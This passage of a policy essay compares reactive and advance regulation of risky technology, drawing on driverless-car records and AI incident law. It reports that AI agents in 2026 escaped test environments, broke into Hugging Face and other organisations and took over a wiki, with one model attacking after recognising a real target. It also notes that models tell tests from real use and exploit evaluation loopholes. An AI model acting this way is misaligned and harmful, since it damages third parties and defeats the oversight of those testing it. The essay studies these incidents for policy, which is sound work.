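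This is a good objection to scenarios in which AI does harm through wide adoption by businesses and governments. It is weaker against deliberate misuse, because someone making a pathogen would not wait for regulatory approval. They would still need materials and laboratory skill, though AI might reduce the skill required. Kapoor and colleagues do not claim these risks are negligible. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and they want several kinds of defence against misuse.

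### Would smaller incidents give warning?

Many hazards give warning. Pesticides killed bees and damaged crops long before anyone suspected them of causing chronic illness in people. Bostrom accepts that small meteor impacts help scientists estimate the chance of a large one. AI systems already fail in small ways every day, so it is reasonable to hope that a large failure would resemble something people had seen before.

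A society might not learn enough from small AI failures to prevent large ones. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at telling a test from real use, and that they exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go unnoticed before release. An AI system that behaved well whenever it detected a test would produce few of the small failures that investigators need. Small incidents may also be of the wrong kind. Investigating a chatbot that gave a patient the wrong dose would reveal little about whether it could help someone start a pandemic. Some damage also builds up towards a threshold. Short raises this possibility for the natural environment, where centuries of harm might end in an irreversible change.

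Even a clear warning helps only if somebody acts on it. In 1974 the US Environmental Protection Agency approved the pesticide leptophos for lettuce and tomatoes despite evidence that it caused nervous disorders. The agency withdrew its approval only after workers at a Texas factory that made it became seriously ill and the press reported their illness.

If a smaller incident came first nine times out of ten and led people to prevent the disaster, the precaution in the earlier example would help only in the remaining tenth of cases. Under the break-even rule, it would then break even at an underlying probability of 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 5,000. This tenfold difference is smaller than the disagreement about the probability itself. The likelihood of a warning is therefore a reason to spend less on precautions, but not to stop spending on them altogether.

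### Can people guard against a failure they have not seen?

Safeguards designed without experience often work less well than expected. The Swedes who wrote rules for safe street layouts in 1970 had little evidence for them, and later data from Oslo supported only one of the rules. Wildavsky and Nichols, in *Nuclear Power Regulation*, warn that the safety systems in a nuclear plant can interfere with one another, so adding more may not make the plant safer.

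*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, observes that risk management tends to work better where the mechanisms that cause harm are well identified, even if the technology is new. Safe System design fits this pattern, since engineers know what a crash at a given speed does to a human body.

By this standard, the case for early safeguards is stronger for biological misuse than for loss of control. Scientists know a great deal about how pathogens spread and how laboratories contain them. AI developers can train models to refuse certain requests, and DNA manufacturers can check orders for dangerous sequences, before an AI-assisted pandemic has ever occurred. Researchers have no comparable understanding of how an AI system might permanently escape human control, so they have less reason to trust any particular safeguard against it.

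Even for biological misuse, many developers have not added safeguards. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing on the report by Bengio and colleagues, says that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools surveyed had any. Among the best-performing tools, 23% had high potential for misuse, and most of those were fully open-source.

Genetic engineering is a partial precedent. In the mid-1970s, people feared that splicing DNA from one organism into another might create new epidemic diseases. Scientists and officials developed rules and safeguards before any such disease had appeared. Morone and Woodhouse report that thousands of experiments followed without any known health problems, and that the fears had mostly faded by the end of the decade. This record shows that scientists could make progress under precautions, but not whether the safeguards prevented a disaster or the danger was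 never real.

Other safeguards do not require anyone to predict the failure in detail. Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want to make it central. Spare hospital capacity would help in any pandemic, and engineers who can run a power grid by hand could cope with many kinds of software failure. Wildavsky treated resilience as the alternative to anticipation, but a government has to build this kind of resilience before the harm occurs, so a law requiring it would be anticipatory.

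Resilience cannot help after an irrecoverable failure, but it may keep some failures from becoming irrecoverable. An engineered virus, for example, would be much less dangerous to a society that could produce a vaccine within weeks.

### Is it worth acting on thin evidence?

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Their report recommends no particular policy.

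Researchers have debated this as "evidence-based AI policy". In 2024, Bommasani and other academics called on governments to base AI policy on a scientific understanding of the risks and how to reduce them. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warned that a high standard of evidence can lead regulators to neglect risks that are hard to study, and argued that governments should begin with rules that help people find and investigate risks. Bommasani and Casper both later helped write the report by Bengio and colleagues. Both groups want better evidence, but it is harder to decide what regulators should do before they have it.

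The record of American vehicle regulation supports Casper and his colleagues on this point, because the safety agency insisted on crash data and ended up requiring mostly devices that were already common. Regulators who cannot wait for data on harm can ask for other evidence, such as whether a model gives a novice useful help with a dangerous laboratory task.

Waiting also has a political drawback. *Regulation of Emerging Risks* (2016), an article in the Vanderbilt Law Review, argues that by the time agencies can justify a rule, the new industry is often powerful enough to block it. The article proposes that agencies impose a moratorium on a risky new technology and organise experiments during it to learn what the rules should be. It applies the idea to fracking, electronic cigarettes and driverless cars.

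During a moratorium, people lose whatever good the technology would have done, which is the harm Wildavsky feared. If AI speeds up medical research, some patients will die because of the delay. A long halt to AI development would therefore be justified only if the probability of disaster were fairly high or the loss enormous, and people disagree most about those two quantities. Testing models before release sacrifices far less, and a government can drop the requirement if it proves useless. Testing also produces some of the missing evidence, although less than it would if models could not detect tests.

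## Driverless cars as a test of both regimes

Driverless cars are AI systems that fail often enough for investigators to count the failures, and a single crash usually hurts only a few people, so governments have been able to try both regimes on them. American federal regulators mostly act after something goes wrong, although California also requires companies to hold permits. Britain has passed a law requiring government approval of a car's driving before anyone may use it on public roads without a human watching.

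### Crash reports, recalls and permits in the United States

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving. NHTSA's current order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), requires a company to report a crash if its system was switched on at any time from 30 seconds beforehand until the crash ended. The company has five days to report if the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag, involved a pedestrian or cyclist, or left a vehicle needing a tow. Operators of driverless cars report less serious crashes monthly, generally those that cause more than $1,000 of damage. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 a day.

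The order covers only physical impacts, so a car that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone does not trigger a report. The agency can still investigate such near misses, as it has with Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the largest American fleet. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its cars because some had passed school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. Waymo said it had already finished installing new software to fix the problem by 17 November. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the agency began to examine in November 2026 whether the remedy had worked, and that most of the reported incidents had happened after the remedy. These later incidents show that the fault persisted after the recall, but they do not prove that the software had no effect, because a growing fleet had another year in which to repeat the mistake.

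Waymo had similar trouble with closed freeway lanes. It issued a first recall in June 2026 (Dent, 2026, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*). Eleven more incidents followed between 1 October and 9 November, according to Rivers (2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). None caused a collision or an injury. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) used its power over Waymo's permits to bar the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways (MyNewsLA, 2026, *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*). Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide. Later that month it recalled all 4,488 of its cars, and the interim remedy was to keep them off freeways. On the same day it issued a separate recall because its cars did not always stay stopped when a police officer signalled them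 to.

These recalls show that a quick software repair may not work. But the company can also use software to withdraw a dangerous capability from the whole fleet at once.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

A more serious failure involved Cruise, the driverless taxi company owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and fled. The impact threw her in front of a Cruise car, which also hit her. Cruise later said its car could not have avoided her.

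The car stopped, but its software had mistaken the frontal collision for a side impact. It therefore tried to pull over, with the woman pinned underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She was severely injured.

Cruise met NHTSA, the DMV and other officials the next day. A law firm that later investigated for the company found that Cruise had meant to play them the full video, but that connection problems sometimes prevented it, according to Fortune (2024). In its early messages to some regulators, Cruise said the car had stopped after hitting the woman but did not mention that the car had dragged her.

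On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. KQED reports that the department considered the cars unsafe and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise soon stopped all its driverless services. On 8 November it recalled its 950 cars to install software that would keep them still after a similar crash (Fortune, 2023).

The law firm's report, published in January 2024, criticised Cruise's managers for "poor leadership" and "mistakes in judgment". By then many of them had lost their jobs, and the company had cut its workforce by 24%. Another Fortune (2024) article reports that Cruise faced a possible fine of $1.5 million for withholding details and had offered to pay $75,000. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were also investigating.

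Cruise issued the recall 37 days after the crash, while General Motors had taken about ten years to recall its faulty ignition switches. The car had recorded what happened, so engineers could find the cause from one crash, whereas a road engineer may need years of crashes to identify a dangerous junction. But the regulators depended on Cruise to tell them what the recording showed.

Someone could also have found this fault in advance by asking what the car should do if a person might be underneath it. Most human drivers would have kept the car still and got out to look.

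### Approval in advance in Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law on 20 May 2024, combines an anticipatory regime with a reactive one. Before approval, a car must meet technical standards and then pass a "self-driving test", in which the government decides whether it can drive safely and legally without human control or monitoring. After approval, regulators can demand data and impose penalties, and the transport secretary must report on the whole fleet every year.

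The Act requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make driverless cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and roads safer overall. *Automated vehicles* (2026), the government's consultation paper, proposes ten principles. The cars should obey traffic law, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather and stay within the conditions their makers designed them for. They should also avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users.

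A careful and competent driver is safer than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. Some respondents to an earlier consultation still thought this standard was too low for a machine. The government decided against a higher standard because nobody had defined one in a measurable way, and because it expected the extra requirements to delay cars that would make the roads safer.

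It also rejected a numerical target, such as requiring a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. Companies testing small fleets in Britain would not cover enough miles to show that they had met it, and crash figures are available only after a car has been approved for the road. Examiners would instead judge how the car behaves in simulation, on test tracks and in road trials.

Two of the draft principles cover what went wrong at Waymo in the autumn of 2026. Under them, cars should obey temporary restrictions at roadworks and respond safely to instructions from the emergency services. But a British examiner might not have found the faults. Waymo says its cars drive millions of miles a week, so eleven closed-lane incidents in 40 days amount to at most about one per million miles across all kinds of road. An examiner could ride for thousands of miles without seeing one. The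 examiner would have a better chance of finding the faults by simulating many different lane closures, but would have to think of the right ones.

Britain has not yet put the system fully into practice, so there is no British record to compare with the American one. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the law firm CMS expects full implementation, including the approval process, in the second half of 2027.

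### How the largest fleet compares with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, mainly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. Waymo compares the number of crashes these cars had with an estimate of the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It counts every crash, regardless of fault. Some of the figures below are calculated from Waymo's percentages.

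| Crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | −82% |
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | −82% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury, pedestrian involved | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury, cyclist involved | 65 | 9 | −86% |
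| Injury, motorcyclist involved | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

The company did this analysis itself, but it used crash reports that NHTSA publishes and methods its researchers had described in peer-reviewed journals. Outside researchers can download the data and check the results.

In *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger made a separate comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, using about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The overall reduction in crashes was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven little, its crash rate was 4% higher than that of human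 drivers.

Teoh and his colleagues had to judge which of Waymo's crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police, since companies report many minor ones. They counted 64 such crashes. Human drivers would have had about 203 over the same distance, at the rate of 4.06 per million miles given by Smart Cities Dive, so a few wrong judgements would not change the conclusion. They could not calculate rates for other companies, because the federal order does not require companies to report their mileage and only Waymo publishes it.

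Waymo's human benchmark has a similar problem with missing reports. The company assumes that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, and raises the human figure to include them. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The comparison for serious injuries does not use this adjustment.

The benchmark leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little, so the impressive results do not cover the roads from which California banned the company in November. The results also include little or no driving in snow and do not adjust for time of day.

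The comparison is with all local drivers, including drunk ones, and with cars of every age. Newer cars explain little of the difference. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo found that Waymo's driverless cars had 92% fewer insurance claims for injury than human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than human drivers in recent models.

Nobody has a comparable crash rate for careful and competent drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. To match Waymo's rate of serious crashes, such drivers would need a rate about one-nineteenth of the average. That seems unlikely, so Waymo's cars probably meet the British standard on city streets, at least in American conditions.

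### Too few miles to judge deaths

Waymo says it has not driven far enough to test whether its cars reduce deaths. At the national rate of about 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about 2.8 deaths over the same distance:

271.3 million × 1.02 / 100 million ≈ 2.8

Cars with the national average death rate would have about a 6% chance of covering Waymo's mileage without a death. So even if nobody had died in a crash with a Waymo car, the record would not show with 95% confidence that Waymo's rate was below average. By the 3/n rule, that would take about 294 million miles without a death. The national average includes freeways and country roads, so it is only a rough guide to city streets.

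A smaller improvement would take far longer to detect. If driverless cars killed 20% fewer people per mile than human drivers, they would have to cover about 7.5 billion miles, about 28 times as far as Waymo has driven, before the difference could be clearly distinguished from chance. A government that insisted on statistical proof of fewer deaths before approving a car could never approve one, because only a large fleet already on the roads could provide that proof.

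Serious injuries offer the best indirect evidence about deaths, because many of the same things cause both. Three serious crashes instead of 58 would be very hard to explain by chance. Waymo's system is also designed to obey speed limits and cannot be impaired by alcohol. Waymo simulated past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and found that its system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But the company ran this simulation itself and covered only crashes that human drivers had had, so it could miss harms that driverless cars cause in new ways. The Cruise car, for example, injured the woman in a way that few human drivers would have.

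The mileage also combines many versions of the software, and a mistake in the next update could affect thousands of cars at once.

### Whether to release a car only slightly safer than people

In 2017 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, compared releasing driverless cars when they were only slightly safer than human drivers with waiting years for much safer ones. According to Waymo's summary of the study, earlier release generally prevented more harm.

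A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose human drivers would cause 40,000 deaths a year, and driverless cars that are 10% safer could take over a fifth of all driving. They would prevent 800 deaths a year:

40,000 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 800

If the government kept driverless cars off the roads for ten years until they were 90% safer, it would give up the chance to prevent 8,000 deaths. The loss would be greater if companies needed experience on public roads to make the cars safer.

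However, early release might delay better cars. At the same share of driving, cars that were 90% safer would prevent 7,200 deaths a year. If early crashes turned the public against driverless cars and delayed these safer cars by just over a year, the delay would cancel the gain from releasing the first cars early. The Cruise crash shows that a single event can take a company's entire fleet off the road.

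People might also travel more if they did not have to drive. Cars that are 10% safer per mile would save nobody if they drove 11% more miles than the cars they replaced. Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, so they would have to drive more than five times as far as the cars they replaced before injury crashes increased.

RAND's argument is therefore strong for cars as safe as Waymo's appear to be, and much weaker for cars that are only 10% safer. For those, the result depends on how the public reacts and how much more people travel, both of which are hard to predict.

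The opposing view is that a system designer must not introduce foreseeable deaths, even to prevent a larger number. A company that releases thousands of identical cars can estimate how many people they will kill. Some of those people would have lived if humans had kept driving, and they cannot benefit from the lives saved elsewhere. On this view, being safer than human drivers is not enough, and Streetsblog USA (2026) has called the human standard "way too low".

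This objection is strongest when the new cars move danger from one group to another. A car that protected its passengers but killed more cyclists would put cyclists at greater risk for other people's safety, which the British principle against disproportionate risk is meant to prevent. The objection is weaker when the risk falls for everyone. Nobody knows in advance whom human drivers or driverless cars will kill, so a cyclist who faces less danger from driverless cars has good reason to want them on the road. Waymo's figures show large reductions for cyclists, pedestrians and motorcyclists. A regulator who keeps such cars off the road also makes a choice that foreseeably leads to deaths, although the regulator does not build the machines that cause them.

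### What Vision Zero implies for a safer car that still kills

Vision Zero does not accept human driving as the standard for safety, because human drivers kill people too. A government following the policy would have no reason to prefer a death caused by a person to one caused by software. If it had good evidence that driverless cars would reduce deaths, it would have to explain any decision to keep them off the roads.

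RAND weighs lives against other lives, a trade-off that Tingvall and Haworth's rule does not address, so the rule does not clearly forbid releasing a car that still kills people occasionally. But under the rule, a company could not use benefits such as cheaper taxis or shorter journeys to justify releasing a car that killed more people than the drivers it replaced.

After release, a regulator satisfied with the careful and competent standard could leave an approved car alone as long as it continued to meet that standard. Under Vision Zero, the company would have to investigate each death or serious injury and change the design to prevent a similar one, even if its cars were already far safer than human drivers. With about three serious crashes in 271 million miles, Waymo could study each one closely.

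The British consultation paper calls it unrealistic to expect driverless cars to have no collisions, and Safe System engineers would agree. A driverless car can brake quickly and still hit a child who runs out from behind a parked van, so it should pass parked vans slowly enough for the child to survive. The road authority could lower the speed limit, and the developer could program the car to slow down further whenever its view is blocked.

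## Regulating AI after harm has occurred

American regulators already had the power to order recalls and suspend permits before a driverless taxi had badly hurt anyone. But governments have created most of their powers over general-purpose AI models, and the chatbots built on them, while harms were happening. They now have four reactive tools: public databases of incidents, laws that require developers to report them, lawsuits and official investigations.

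### Incident databases

Reporting to an incident database is voluntary, and an entry carries no penalty. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor based on news stories. An AI program summarises each story and labels it an "incident" if harm occurred or a "hazard" if harm was only plausible.

The number of entries is a poor measure of whether AI is becoming more dangerous because it partly reflects news coverage, as two entries show. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), from July, attributes a real cyberattack to a malfunction during testing. OECD's *EU Warns of Security Risks as AI Systems Escape Test Environments* (2026), from August, covers officials' warnings about such escapes. The program labelled the August story a hazard because it mentioned no actual harm.

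The databases can still help start an official process. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that works on AI risk, developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must monitor incident databases, media reports and research papers for serious incidents involving their models.

### Mandatory reports in California and the EU

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Besides some duties before release, it requires them to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

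- Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which a model helps with a weapon, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.
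- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

The developer must report the incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an authority such as the police within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but from 2027 the office must produce an anonymised summary each year. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue can face a penalty of up to $1 million, less than 0.2% of its revenue, for failing to report.

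The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, as one that leads to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report such incidents "without undue delay". The voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for these reports, which run from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

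| What happened | First report in California | First report under the EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days, if it amounts to a catastrophe | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 15 days, if it meets one of the four definitions | 5 days |
| Death of one person | 15 days, if it followed from loss of control or access to the weights | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days, if it meets one of the four definitions | 15 days |
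| Deception that raises catastrophic risk but harms nobody | 15 days | No clear deadline |

Under the EU code, the developer then sends updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a report should include data on related near misses. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

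California's definitions exclude most of the recurring harms that resemble road crashes. A teenager's suicide after months of talking to a chatbot would not qualify unless the developer had lost control of the model or someone had tampered with its weights. The EU definition could include such a death, but the duty applies only to developers of the most capable models, and a small company can run a popular chatbot on a less capable model.

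### The deaths of Character.AI users

Character.AI is an American service on which people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide on 28 February 2024 after months of such conversations. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October.

| Step | Date | Months since his death |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia sues, and the company announces new protections for minors | 22 October 2024 | 8 |
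| The company introduces a separate model for teenagers | December 2024 | 9 |
| A federal judge lets most of Garcia's claims proceed | 21 May 2025 | 15 |
| The Federal Trade Commission demands information from seven chatbot companies | 11 September 2025 | 18 |
| California's governor signs a law on companion chatbots | 13 October 2025 | 19 |
| The company ends open-ended chats for under-18s | 25 November 2025 | 21 |
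| The California law takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 22 |
| The company and Google agree to settle with several families | January 2026 | 22 |
| The company announces its bankruptcy | 12 October 2026 | 31 |

No law required the company to report the death, so the process began only when a parent sued. Another user, 13-year-old Juliana Peralta of Colorado, had died in November 2023, three months before Setzer. Her family did not sue until September 2025.

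To sue, an injured person must be able to identify a defendant, who pays if they lose or settle. Garcia claimed that the company had designed a defective product and failed to warn parents about it. The company replied that the chatbot's words were constitutionally protected speech, but Judge Anne Conway was not prepared to accept that argument so early in the case. Garcia also sued Google, which had licensed the company's technology and rehired its founders. The parties settled before trial, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused her son's death.

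The lawsuits probably changed Character.AI's behaviour, since the company announced its first protections on the day Garcia sued. It took another 13 months to end open-ended chats for minors, its most far-reaching step. Cruise, which already needed permits from a regulator, recalled its driverless cars 37 days after a single crash. No regulator had to approve Character.AI before children could use it.

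The new laws protect children who have not yet been harmed, on every companion service they cover. California's Senate Bill 243, which Garcia supported, requires companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A similar New York law took effect in November 2025. A reactive process led to anticipatory rules, as it did in Sweden when engineers applied the lessons of one fatal crash to other roads.

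Character.AI's bankruptcy shows a weakness of lawsuits. Investors once valued the company at more than $1 billion, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). In December the company announced a winning bid of just over $32 million for its platform, subject to court approval. In the United States, bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits against a company, and claimants must share what is left with its other creditors. The fear of damages also deters a company less if it could never pay for the harm it might cause.

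Lawsuits become harder still when several companies contribute to a harm. One firm may train a model, another adapt it and a third offer it to customers. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that none of them fully understands how the system works. Legal responsibility usually depends on whether someone could have foreseen the danger and taken precautions. Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft helped to fund, expect this test to work less well as AI systems act more independently.

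### The agent incidents of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) had left a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face had announced the breach five days earlier. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI staff had seen the first warning signs in late May, and the test continued after an alert in June.

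OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar failures. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began to review its own tests on 23 July and found within a day that its models had broken into the systems of three other organisations, the first of them in April. It notified Irregular, the partner that ran the tests, on 27 July, began contacting the organisations the same day, and published its findings on 30 July. Anthropic had been unaware of the break-ins for as long as three months, and the two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed them either.

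The victims suffered real but apparently limited breaches. The incidents were near misses compared with what agents with such abilities might have done. California's reporting law did not cover them. A state official told a hearing on 10 August that the OpenAI case "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why the law was unlikely to apply. Three of the four definitions require serious harm or injury. The fourth requires deception, outside a test designed to provoke it, with evidence of a materially higher catastrophic risk. Each of these elements was open to dispute. Laws in New York and Illinois use the same definitions. Arnold and Llerena observe that a report is meant to supply the information that the law expects the developer to have before it reports.

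California's emergency office replied that the legislature had not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That argument is reasonable for an ordinary hack but less convincing when a developer's own models carry out the attack. OpenAI itself has since called for a stronger law, and the state's attorney general has opened an investigation.

A further case came to light in September, when OpenAI confirmed that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki for about two months in the spring. Outside researchers discovered the takeover, not OpenAI's own monitoring or a regulator's. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the company later sent the European Commission an incident report. The Commission would not say when it received the report, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reported without undue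 delay.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, twelve days after OpenAI's first disclosure. By 1 September it had sent questions to more than 30 AI companies, a step before any formal investigation, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about the incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the Commission found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. The Commission's questions to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

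By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said officials were still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). More than four months after the first disclosures, the Commission had asked many questions but announced no formal finding or penalty.

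It may also lack the legal power to impose one. The AI Act exempts research, and its reporting duty applies to models a company has placed on the market. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an unreleased research model. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but some lawyers doubt this. If the lawyers are right, the law is weakest when developers are testing their most capable models.

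If the Act does apply and a company's answers to the Commission's questions are insufficient, the Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model and its source code, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains.

### Why AI incidents are harder to learn from than crashes

Road researchers can divide deaths by the distance people drive. Nobody publishes a comparable figure for AI, such as the hours that minors spend with companion chatbots, so a rise in reported harm may only mean that more people are using the product. From July 2027, California's chatbot law will require companies to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, but not how many people used the chatbot or for how long.

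The missing figure matters even for a harm as grave as suicide. Suppose that two million minors use a service, and that five in every 100,000 people of their age die by suicide each year. About 100 users would then die in a year even if the service had no effect:

2,000,000 × 5 / 100,000 = 100

To find out whether the service raised the risk, researchers would need the actual number of deaths and a comparison group of equally troubled children who did not use it. A transcript can still show how a chatbot answered one child in distress, and that answer may be enough to judge the design unacceptable.

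Anthropic's review shows that a developer can report a measure of exposure when it chooses to. The company checked 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet and found that six led to a breach, or about one in 23,500. Four of the six involved the same organisation and the same test, so they were hardly independent. But another developer could compare its own rate with this one, which it could not do with only a count of three incidents.

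Reports are also selective, so the companies that disclose the most may look the most dangerous. Coverage of one incident also leads people to search for others. Police, by contrast, record nearly every road death. If AI companies report more incidents in 2027 than in 2026, the new laws and the publicity could explain the whole increase.

People also disagree about causes, even when they accept the same facts. Anthropic regards its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in how its models behave, because it had mistakenly told the models they had no internet access. It also acknowledges that one model continued its attack after recognising that the target was real. An outside investigator might give that more weight, since a company that investigates itself has an interest in the answer.

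By the time an inquiry ends, the developer has often replaced the model, whereas a road junction usually keeps its layout until someone rebuilds it. Character.AI had given teenagers a different model five months before Judge Conway ruled on Garcia's claims. The three Anthropic models behaved differently from one another in similar situations, so a remedy based on the oldest might not suit the newest.

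AI investigators have one advantage over crash investigators. A developer can keep an old model and its records and run the same situation many times, which nobody can do with a fatal crash. But relevant information is often lost or overwritten by the time developers learn of an incident, so the Commission wants them to start keeping records before anything goes wrong.

### Proposals for an investigator and near-miss reports

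The outside investigation of the OpenAI incident depended on the company's consent. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, published their report in late August. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. They could therefore study what the agents had done, but not whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner.

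In US aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and recommends changes, while a separate agency writes the rules. The Board can demand evidence, and the law bars its conclusions about cause from lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for witnesses to be frank. An AI investigator with similar powers could require a developer to preserve the model and its records, and could question every company in the supply chain.

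Companies might object that an investigator would see trade secrets or learn how to repeat an attack. Confidentiality rules could deal with much of this, since aircraft makers also have secrets. A shortage of expertise is a harder problem, because many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies an investigator would examine. Bereaved families might resent a rule that kept an official finding out of court, though they could still sue and gather their own evidence.

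Aviation and nuclear power also learn from near misses. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding, but that airline had warned only its own pilots. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of such events, and pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. The valve failure in the Three Mile Island accident resembled one at an Ohio nuclear plant 18 months earlier, but the operators at Three Mile Island had not learned of it. After the accident, the nuclear industry founded an institute to share such experience.

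Arnold and Llerena propose requiring developers to report surprising capabilities and safety failures, including those in unreleased models, even when nobody has been hurt. To limit the burden, a developer could send a short notice at once and the details after dealing with the problem. Anthropic's review is the best evidence that this could work for AI, because it found breaches dating back to April within three days of another company's disclosure.

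Tim Laseter, quoted in UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026), warns that badly designed rules could discourage companies from reporting voluntarily. Neither OpenAI's first disclosure nor Anthropic's appears to have been legally required. A company that expects a fine may also search less thoroughly for its own failures. Arnold and Llerena see a similar danger in any duty that applies only to companies that carry out a risk assessment, since a company could avoid the duty by skipping the assessment. They would set minimum requirements for assessments and let companies report anonymously. But anonymity offers little protection when so few companies build frontier models that readers can guess which one had the incident.

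Other critics doubt that nuclear power is a good model at all, because AI has uses throughout the economy, is harder to detect and develops faster. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear technology and replies that a precedent can be useful even where the two fields differ, for example by showing what would not work. For near-miss reports, the differences matter less among frontier developers, who are few and run similar tests, than among the many thousands of businesses that use their models.

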